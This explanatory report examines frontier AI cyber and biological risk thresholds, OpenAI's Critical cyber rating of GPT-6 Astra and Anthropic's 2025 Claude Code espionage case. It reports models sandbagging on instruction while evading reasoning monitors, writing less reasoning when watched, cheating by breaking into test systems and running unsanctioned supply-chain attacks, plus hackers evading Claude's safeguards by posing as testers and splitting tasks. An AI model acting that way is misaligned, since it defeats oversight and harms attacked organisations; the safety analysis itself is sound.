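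Here 1 marks the values with AI and 0 marks the values without it. The last step is to multiply by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 if anyone can use the model online but the developer keeps the weights. It is 2 if anyone can download the weights, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. It is close to 0 if only the developer's staff can use the model.

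For phishing, for example, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The calculation includes AI's help to new attacks but not to those that would have happened anyway, although experienced criminals are probably among the first to adopt a useful tool. If AI also helped existing attackers, so that all 96 million attempts succeeded 12% of the time, phishing would cost $115.2 billion a year and the added harm would rise to $35.2 billion.

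### Translating the cyber thresholds

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google's cyber uplift level 1 correspond to roughly the same harm: large-scale attacks on defended targets with meaningful help from AI. But because OpenAI defines its level by what a model can do and Google by the harm that results, a rater comparing them has to estimate how much harm OpenAI's capability would cause under a particular kind of release. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google or Anthropic.

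Even the classification of Google's threshold is open to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as capability-based, like OpenAI's. Google's wording supports Anterola and colleagues' classification because it explicitly mentions harm, but in practice Google relies heavily on hacking exercises to decide whether a model is near the threshold.

The two companies' ratings also raise doubts about how similar their thresholds are. In February 2026 OpenAI apparently rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, while Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same month, below its cyber level. The models may have differed in skill, and OpenAI probably rated its model High as a precaution. But if the thresholds describe the same harm, the companies seem to require different amounts of evidence before they act.

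### The cyber numbers

The cyber calculation starts from an estimate of what cybercrime costs today. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its own estimate is $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total is made up of about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. It includes online fraud as well as hacking, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations.

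Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten routes and estimate how much public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add to each. Their figures, grouped by type of attack, are below.

| Type of attack | Annual harm without AI | Added annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill attacks, such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
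| Organised intrusions into large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| Advanced attacks using unknown flaws or compromised suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or at national scale | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

Low-skill attacks make up about 73% of the added harm, but this share is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues describe nearly all the inputs as their own priors, and they chose the figures for the ten routes to total $500 billion, so raising one figure would mean lowering another.

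Some of the inputs look doubtful. The figures imply that an average year without AI has 1.2 successful attacks costing $10 billion each. Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high estimate for the cost of WannaCry, the worm that spread around the world in 2017, so the calculation treats attacks on that scale as roughly yearly events.

The ransomware figures are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, models a scenario in which ten gangs each attack 200 small or medium-sized companies a year. If 6.4% of attacks succeed and each success costs $0.8 million, the annual harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million. The researchers checked this against what gang members would earn and the $813 million in ransoms that victims paid worldwide in 2024. In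 their example, the total harm of an attack is about five times the ransom. At that ratio, worldwide ransoms would imply roughly $4 billion of harm, but Anterola and colleagues assign $155 billion to the two routes that include ransomware. Unrecorded payments and costlier attacks on large companies may explain part of this nearly fortyfold gap.

Anterola and colleagues use a 60% success rate for intrusions into large companies, taken from AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated network without active defenders. They also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of completing each phase of an attack, which gave 8.4%. They acknowledge this sevenfold difference as an unsolved problem. Using the lower rate would reduce their estimate of the added harm from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

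Anterola and colleagues also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, which is why they call $67.9 billion an upper bound. This assumption matters most for phishing and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders used AI to prevent half the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they prevented all of it, to $18.25 billion. But $67.9 billion doesn't seem to be an upper bound, because existing attackers may benefit from AI too. If all attackers, old and new, reached the assumed success rates for low-skill attacks and organised intrusions, the added harm from those attacks alone would be about $164 billion.

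### Weaker models score nearly as high

The method's estimates differ much less between models than one would expect. It puts expected harm at $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview and $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which Anterola and colleagues credit with taking over AISI's network in 2 of 10 runs. The estimate for a model that never completed the attack would still be about $49.9 billion, because they assume that it helps just as much with phishing and fraud.

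A limit on added harm would therefore be a poor way to detect when hacking ability becomes dangerous. All three models would exceed a limit of $40 billion, and only Mythos Preview would exceed one of $60 billion, but the baseline is too uncertain to justify choosing either. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year rather than $500 billion, every figure shrinks to a fifth, and none of the models reaches $14 billion.

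### Annual totals and single disasters

Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion, the amount of property damage in the definition of a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. But that definition refers to a single incident, while their totals add up many crimes over a year. A million $1,000 thefts would reach $1 billion, though none would be a catastrophe under the statute. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use the figure only as an order-of-magnitude reference.

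The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion. In their calculation, only attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks cost more than $1 billion on average. Their inputs imply that Mythos Preview would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or one every 380 years. Some attacks through compromised suppliers, which they put at $500 million on average, would also exceed $1 billion, so the real interval would be shorter. Even so, a model whose expected annual harm is 68 times the threshold can still be unlikely to cause the kind of event that the law describes.

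The annual total still matters because, as Lukosiute and colleagues point out, cybercrime does its damage through many small incidents. They add that the EU's Code of Practice may cover this kind of harm. A company that considers only single disasters could miss most of the harm its model does. But a regulator would need to decide which kind of harm a threshold is for and choose a figure to match. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so $67.9 billion would not qualify.

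### How the model is released

Changing the release affects expected harm far more than changing the model does. These totals are for a model like Mythos Preview and use the $500 billion baseline.

| Who can use the model | Added annual harm |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
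| Only vetted users | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users varies with the attacker. Anterola and colleagues assume that identity checks would remove 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers but only 91% from states, whose hackers can pose as legitimate customers. To bring the total below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

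This supports the idea that a capability level alone is a poor guide to harm, but the multipliers are also guesses. If vetting let through a little more than three times as much harm as the authors assume, the total for vetted users would exceed $1 billion. The authors suggest independent auditors could measure how often false identities get through, how often users defeat the filters, and how well the company protects the weights. Most capability schemes leave these questions until after the rating, so the proposal would be useful even if nobody believed the dollar figures.

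### The proposed minimum is a capability threshold

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber minimum on whether a model can complete AISI's 32-step attack at all within 100 million tokens, not on an amount of harm. A model that could do so would need stronger safeguards. They say this rule would stand even if the harm figures changed. They also propose higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws without help and for breaking into hardened targets.

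They prefer "more than zero" to a success rate such as 5% because it is harder to dispute. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold 40% of the time if tested with ten runs and 64% of the time with twenty. Fixing the number of runs in advance, as they propose, would at least treat all models alike.

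The minimum would also have taken effect later than OpenAI's own threshold did. OpenAI was apparently already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, even though the model completed the attack in none of its ten runs. A common minimum can reasonably be less strict than the most careful company's practice. In April 2026, it would mainly have affected Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross.

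### Why biology yields no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons in principle, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues could not fill in any of its three values because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide the data. Experts can estimate the values but have no outcomes to check them against. In cyber, researchers can at least compare an estimate with ransom payments or insurance claims.

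Physical work is the other obstacle. A biological attack requires a series of steps, some of which depend mainly on information and others on materials, equipment and practical skill. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an informational step has a 50% chance of success and two physical steps have chances of 10% and 2%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or one in 1,000. If a model makes the informational step certain, the overall chance doubles to one in 500, and it can rise further only if the physical steps become more likely to succeed.

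Existing tests mostly measure the informational steps, where the best models have little room to improve. Trials that follow people through more of the process are closer to what the formula requires, but they are small, and outsiders cannot repeat them. In Anthropic's trials, people helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and people helped by Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without published confidence intervals, it is hard to tell whether any of these differences is real.

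Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold would look like without setting one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each step, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if the simulation showed that the model could plausibly double the overall chance of success, provided the help came at the difficult physical steps. They add that AI design tools and laboratory automation are already weakening some physical barriers, so experts would have to repeat the exercise.

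Even if the estimates existed, comparing the domains would require converting casualties into dollars. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is about $20 million a person. OpenAI's definition of severe harm pairs thousands of casualties with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or roughly $100 million a person. Probably neither was meant as an exchange rate, but a biological risk measured in casualties would look about five times larger relative to a cyber risk measured in dollars under OpenAI's ratio than under SB 53's.

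### Why AI research has a speed limit instead

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues abandon expected harm as a measure. Faster research could make every other danger worse, but there is no precedent and no specific route from research to damage that they could quantify. They instead look for a rate of progress that would meet the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and arrive at five times the normal pace for at least three months.

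They derive this from the extra progress each threshold allows. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal pace, which produces two years' worth of progress in one year, or one extra year. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace for "several months". Three months at that pace produces 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 years' worth of progress instead of 0.25, which is also one extra year. Google says only that progress must accelerate substantially, so its threshold fits either figure.

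To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Anthropic's version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had improved by about 16.4 points a year between early 2024 and early 2025, so the pace had risen by a factor of 2.66. That is well short of a fivefold increase but more than a doubling, and it could have met the speed criterion in Anthropic's threshold if the company had expected the pace to continue and attributed much of it to automation.

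The two thresholds are equivalent only over the periods that Anterola and colleagues chose. If a company worked at three times the normal pace for two years, it would gain four extra years of progress, four times the amount they used to set the limit, without reaching five times the normal pace. A limit on total extra progress would catch this. The index also can't show whether automation or additional computing power caused an acceleration, though they argue that rapid progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause.

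The common scale of harm could thus cover two of the three domains, but in practice it covers only one. It omits even the autonomy risks that seem easiest to connect to damage, such as a model copying itself or sabotaging its operators' work.

### A network of probabilities

Another way to connect evidence to risk is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects the probability of another. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They had reviewed companies' cyber thresholds and found yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities, unclear baselines and undefined words such as "meaningful". The coding company Magic was one of a few exceptions, setting its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

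The main example is phishing. It draws on an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised AI messages, against 12% for ordinary phishing. If an analyst thinks half of phishing messages are now AI-written, the chance that a given message succeeds is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12%, or 33%. If new evidence raises the AI share to 80%, the chance becomes about 46%. The network can also estimate how likely it is that a successful message was AI-written. With the original half-and-half split, that chance is 0.27/0.33, or 82%. A full network would add email filters, staff training and many other factors, and update them all whenever new evidence arrived.

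A network could correct some of the weaknesses in Anterola and colleagues' calculation, which uses single values for its inputs and adds up the routes as if they were independent. Criminals often use passwords stolen in one attack to carry out another. A network can represent that connection and show how uncertainty about the inputs affects the final estimate.

It would still require guesses. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and found no standard method for turning a test result into a probability. A large network may make the necessary judgements easier to inspect, but it also requires more of them. The researchers also accept that deciding how much risk is intolerable is a matter for society rather than statistics.

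### Should an estimate of harm trigger action?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use estimates of harm to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Anterola and colleagues follow this advice, so their harm figures don't determine their cyber minimum.

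The case for setting limits on harm itself is strongest when comparing domains. If a company measures both cyber and biological risk in deaths or dollars, it can apply the same limit to both and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most damage. Capability thresholds in different domains may unintentionally allow quite different levels of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they also tend to reflect whether harm is possible and to neglect circumstances such as the number of attackers. Setting a limit on harm in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

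The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. Besides the lack of past incidents, the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. Companies also have a commercial reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate each step of an attack, so that no single expert controls the result.

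The cyber figures support this objection. AI would have to increase cybercrime by only 0.2% to add $1 billion a year to a $500 billion total. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to directly detect gradual increases due to AI. So nobody could confirm afterwards that a model had crossed such a threshold, or disprove a company's claim that it had not.

Better estimates would not settle where to put the limit either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of established industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people varied from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators with decades of accident records differ by a factor of 100,000, so a common unit is unlikely to be enough for AI companies to agree on a number.

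But companies that rely on capability thresholds still have to judge risk. When OpenAI decides that help to a novice is "meaningful", or Google decides that harm is "severe", it does so without publishing the numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI 0% on expressing its risk tolerance as a probability and an amount of harm. An explicit estimate can be badly wrong, but it at least lets other people find the assumption they disagree with.

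Estimates seem most useful when they concern one capability and one kind of attack. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026) estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write exploits powerful enough for a worm like WannaCry, the added damage would be billions of dollars a year. In a small survey of security experts and forecasters, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if the capability was widely available. The report recommends that companies test for this capability and consider safeguards if they find it, though its experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would help most.

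Even in cyber, this approach becomes harder as the disasters get larger. Another GovAI study from the same month, listed under *Threat Modeling*, considers a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Analysts have plenty of data on ordinary cybercrime, but the cyber catastrophes that most concern AI developers have almost as few precedents as biological ones.

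## GPT-6 Astra: what the top cyber level triggered

OpenAI first had to act on its Critical level in August 2026, for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. No customer had used the model yet, so the rating was based on tests rather than a record of attacks.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It began isolating its test environments for the model, restricting the networks and tools Astra could reach, and strengthening the protection and encryption of the model's weights. It also monitored all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows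 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The rating was only part of the reason. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, but it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused training for as long, or at all, because of Astra's test results alone.

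The rating had a clearer effect on monitoring. OpenAI's new monitoring system covered training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

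On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later. Most of the internal restrictions began before the confirmation, while the rating was still precautionary, so the confirmation date is a poor guide to when the rating changed OpenAI's behaviour. Starting the restrictions early was sensible, because a model that can hack may be dangerous to test before anyone has finished measuring how well it hacks.

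### The evidence for Critical

A model can be rated Critical for either zero-day exploits or novel end-to-end attacks, and OpenAI apparently judged that Astra met the first condition. It explained the rating by saying that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's expert tests addressed the same ability.

The benchmarks were the weakest part of the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that the score might be inflated, because the model could remember published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that had become public after Astra's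 training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI also tested Astra on two real targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, because a benchmark that starts from a known flaw can't show that a model finds new ones. OpenAI's experts supplied a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

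Two targets are few when the definition requires "many". The outside security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the "hard" challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any in the top "elite" class. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

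Whether Astra was Critical therefore depended partly on the definition of "hardened". OpenAI's experts called the operating system Astra broke into hardened, while Irregular reserved "fully hardened" for targets that withstood Astra. A rater who applied Irregular's standard and required more than a few targets could have left Astra at High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems right for a model that had found new flaws in so many kinds of product. The rating was a judgement by experts rather than the automatic result of a test score.

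### What the framework had required

Because the 2025 framework had left its Critical standard unwritten, OpenAI had to work out much of its response in August 2026.

| In the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until the company has specified adequate protections | Paused work that did not meet its new controls and continued work that did |
| Security controls to a Critical standard, not yet written | Isolated workloads, encrypted saved versions of the model and restricted access to the internet |
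| Safeguards to a Critical standard, not yet written | Monitored all use with tools, required alignment tests before internal use and limited customers' access to cyber functions |

On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, or at the latest when it confirmed the rating. On a looser reading, the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies its protections, and it listed some on the day it announced the possible rating. News reports differed in a similar way. Fortune described a commitment to pause development at Critical, while Axios wrote that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards.

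The looser reading is defensible, since stopping everything would also have stopped safeguard testing. But it leaves the trigger weak, because OpenAI defined the Critical standard, built protections to meet it and judged them good enough within four weeks, with a product waiting for release. A standard written in 2025 might have had some details wrong, but OpenAI could not have tailored it to this model.

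OpenAI reported that the slowdown had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI released Astra to the public but withheld most of its advanced cyber functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explained that ordinary users could ask for defensive help, such as secure code review, but that the model refused to create exploits. A small group of testers got broader access, which OpenAI planned to extend to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The system card reports how often the models completed two kinds of security work under each form of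 access.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A hospital's security team outside the programme could therefore ask Astra to look for flaws, but would almost never get the exploits that show which flaws matter most. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. That loss matters because attackers may have other models.

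OpenAI also warned that its monitors might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, especially long ones, even if they had nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops. OpenAI said it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

Ordinary users had already lost access to most of these cyber functions at the High level. GPT-5.6 Sol created only 5% of the requested exploits under ordinary access, so moving up to Critical changed little about which requests the model would fulfill. It did more to make the limits harder to evade and to increase monitoring. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better, made it refuse more requests from accounts that looked risky, and began checking customers' agents for harmful actions that nobody had asked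 for. On 22 September, the company released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper GPT-6 model that it treated as High in cyber, with the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One model at three levels

Astra held a different rating in each of OpenAI's three domains when it went on sale.

| Domain | Rating on 3 September 2026 | Main evidence | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Benchmarks, newly found flaws and expert tests | Tighter security, wider monitoring and restricted cyber functions |
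| Biological and chemical | High, as a precaution | Three of four laboratory-knowledge tests above their pass marks | Refusals, filters and separate access for vetted researchers |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Research tasks, including a debugging test below its pass mark | No safeguards required by this rating |

The biological rating shows how much a result can depend on how refusals are scored. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the pass mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This is a reasonable way to estimate an upper limit, since the model may know answers it refuses to give. But it means that better safety training can't lower the rating, and that the score doesn't measure how much the model knows. Two of the three tests on which Astra scored above the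 pass mark may also have become too easy to be useful.

Astra scored below the pass mark on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical in biology. The tests include predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI called the pass marks preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. In self-improvement, Astra solved 78% of a set of debugging problems from OpenAI's research, which was below the mark for High.

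OpenAI met the requirements of each domain separately, though the encryption it added because of the cyber rating also protected Astra's biological knowledge. Its controls on customers were more specific to each domain. A vetted virologist could get help with sensitive biology without also getting access to exploits, and the reverse was true for a vetted security researcher. A customer who knew only Astra's highest level could not have worked out what the model would do.

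The lower ratings are also reliable only if Astra was trying to do well on the tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such deception. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it held back in the biology or self-improvement tests, but it does make a low score from Astra less reassuring than the same score from Sol.

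### A second rater's test

The UK's AI Security Institute published its own evidence on 1 December, almost three months after the release. It tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had been through a security review and which had no planted way in, so the models had to find a route that the testers did not know about. The institute's earlier network, The Last Ones, had much weaker security.

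GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the testing equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. With 11 successes in 11 completed runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's true success rate extends down to about 72%, which would still be a very large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

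The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the simulation had no security team watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion during those five hours and shut it down. The head start makes it uncertain whether the models could have got in from outside, but if all three began with the same access, it would not explain why Sol failed.

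This evidence complements OpenAI's. The company's expert tests mostly involved single pieces of software, so they addressed the first condition for Critical. Taking over a whole network is closer to the second condition, which is carrying out a novel attack when given a goal. The institute considered its result to support the Critical rating. Because the two raters used different tests, their agreement is some evidence for the rating, though a strict reader could still object that an undefended network is not a hardened target.

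The result is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI should have released the model, because the test measured capability and the case for release depends on residual risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the success rate does not apply to the public version. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

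### Should a Critical model be on sale?

OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", as its framework requires for release. Four private testing companies with privileged information about the safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But in its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them before release.

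The opposing argument is that a model at the top level should not be released widely, at least at first. OpenAI reserves Critical for dangers without a ready precedent, so safeguards against them have no track record. If those safeguards fail after a general release, anyone may gain access to the capability. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, traced the controversy to the narrower worry that OpenAI was selling a more dangerous model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

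The safeguards were better than before. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. A 91.5% refusal rate is also not enough by itself to stop a persistent attacker. Someone who tried twenty prompts chosen at random from the set would get at least one past the model about 83% of the time. The overall risk is lower, because the attacker would then have to get past separate filters and avoid a ban. But OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

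OpenAI also argued that Astra could help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers used them. This is a good reason to give the model to defenders, but OpenAI could have done that without a general release, as Anthropic had with Claude Mythos Preview. The better argument for selling Astra widely is that most customers want it for work unrelated to hacking, and a ban would block that work too. This argument holds only if OpenAI can restrict Astra's dangerous hacking abilities while leaving the rest of the model available.

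OpenAI had to control both misuse by customers and the danger that Astra might attack something without being asked. The evidence on the second danger was mixed. OpenAI built a test in which a model could cheat on a hacking task by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they trust) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra may behave well in the kind of situation OpenAI knew to test for and worse in others.

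Monitoring is meant to catch what alignment training misses, but OpenAI's monitors for customers run alongside the model's work and may intervene too late. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. In that test, a monitor that could see both the model's actions and its reasoning still caught every attack, which is a strong reason to monitor both. According to the system card, AISI had too little time before the release to finish testing how well Astra might evade monitors while working as an agent. Astra's rating did not require OpenAI to wait for that result. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Delaying the release by a few more weeks would have been a modest way to keep that promise, and would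 have let AISI report on both problems before the public had the model.

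## The 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign: acting on observed misuse

OpenAI restricted Astra because of its test results, before any customer had used it. A year earlier, Anthropic was responding to actual misuse. In mid-September 2025 it found that hackers were using Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

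The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also built software that split each intrusion into small tasks, most of which looked harmless on their own. Claude mostly used open-source tools that professional testers also use.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December that he was highly confident the group worked for the Chinese Communist Party (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He cited technical evidence from the network the hackers used to hide their connections, and said the targets matched known Chinese interests. The hackers also kept Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and public holidays. Another state could imitate the choice of targets and the hours, so the technical evidence matters most, but Anthropic has not published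 it. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate partly on the speed of the requests, which reached several operations a second, faster than a person could type instructions. Graham compared the result to a ten-person team managed by one operator.

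The percentage of the work attributed to Claude depends on whether one counts time or decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed between about 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples. But they made most of the major decisions. They chose all the targets and approved each move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to steal. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the phrase "partially autonomous", which seems fairer than Anthropic's description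 of an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts were divided. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial" but was alarmed that an AI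 had coordinated them. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, security researcher Dan Tentler questioned whether attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

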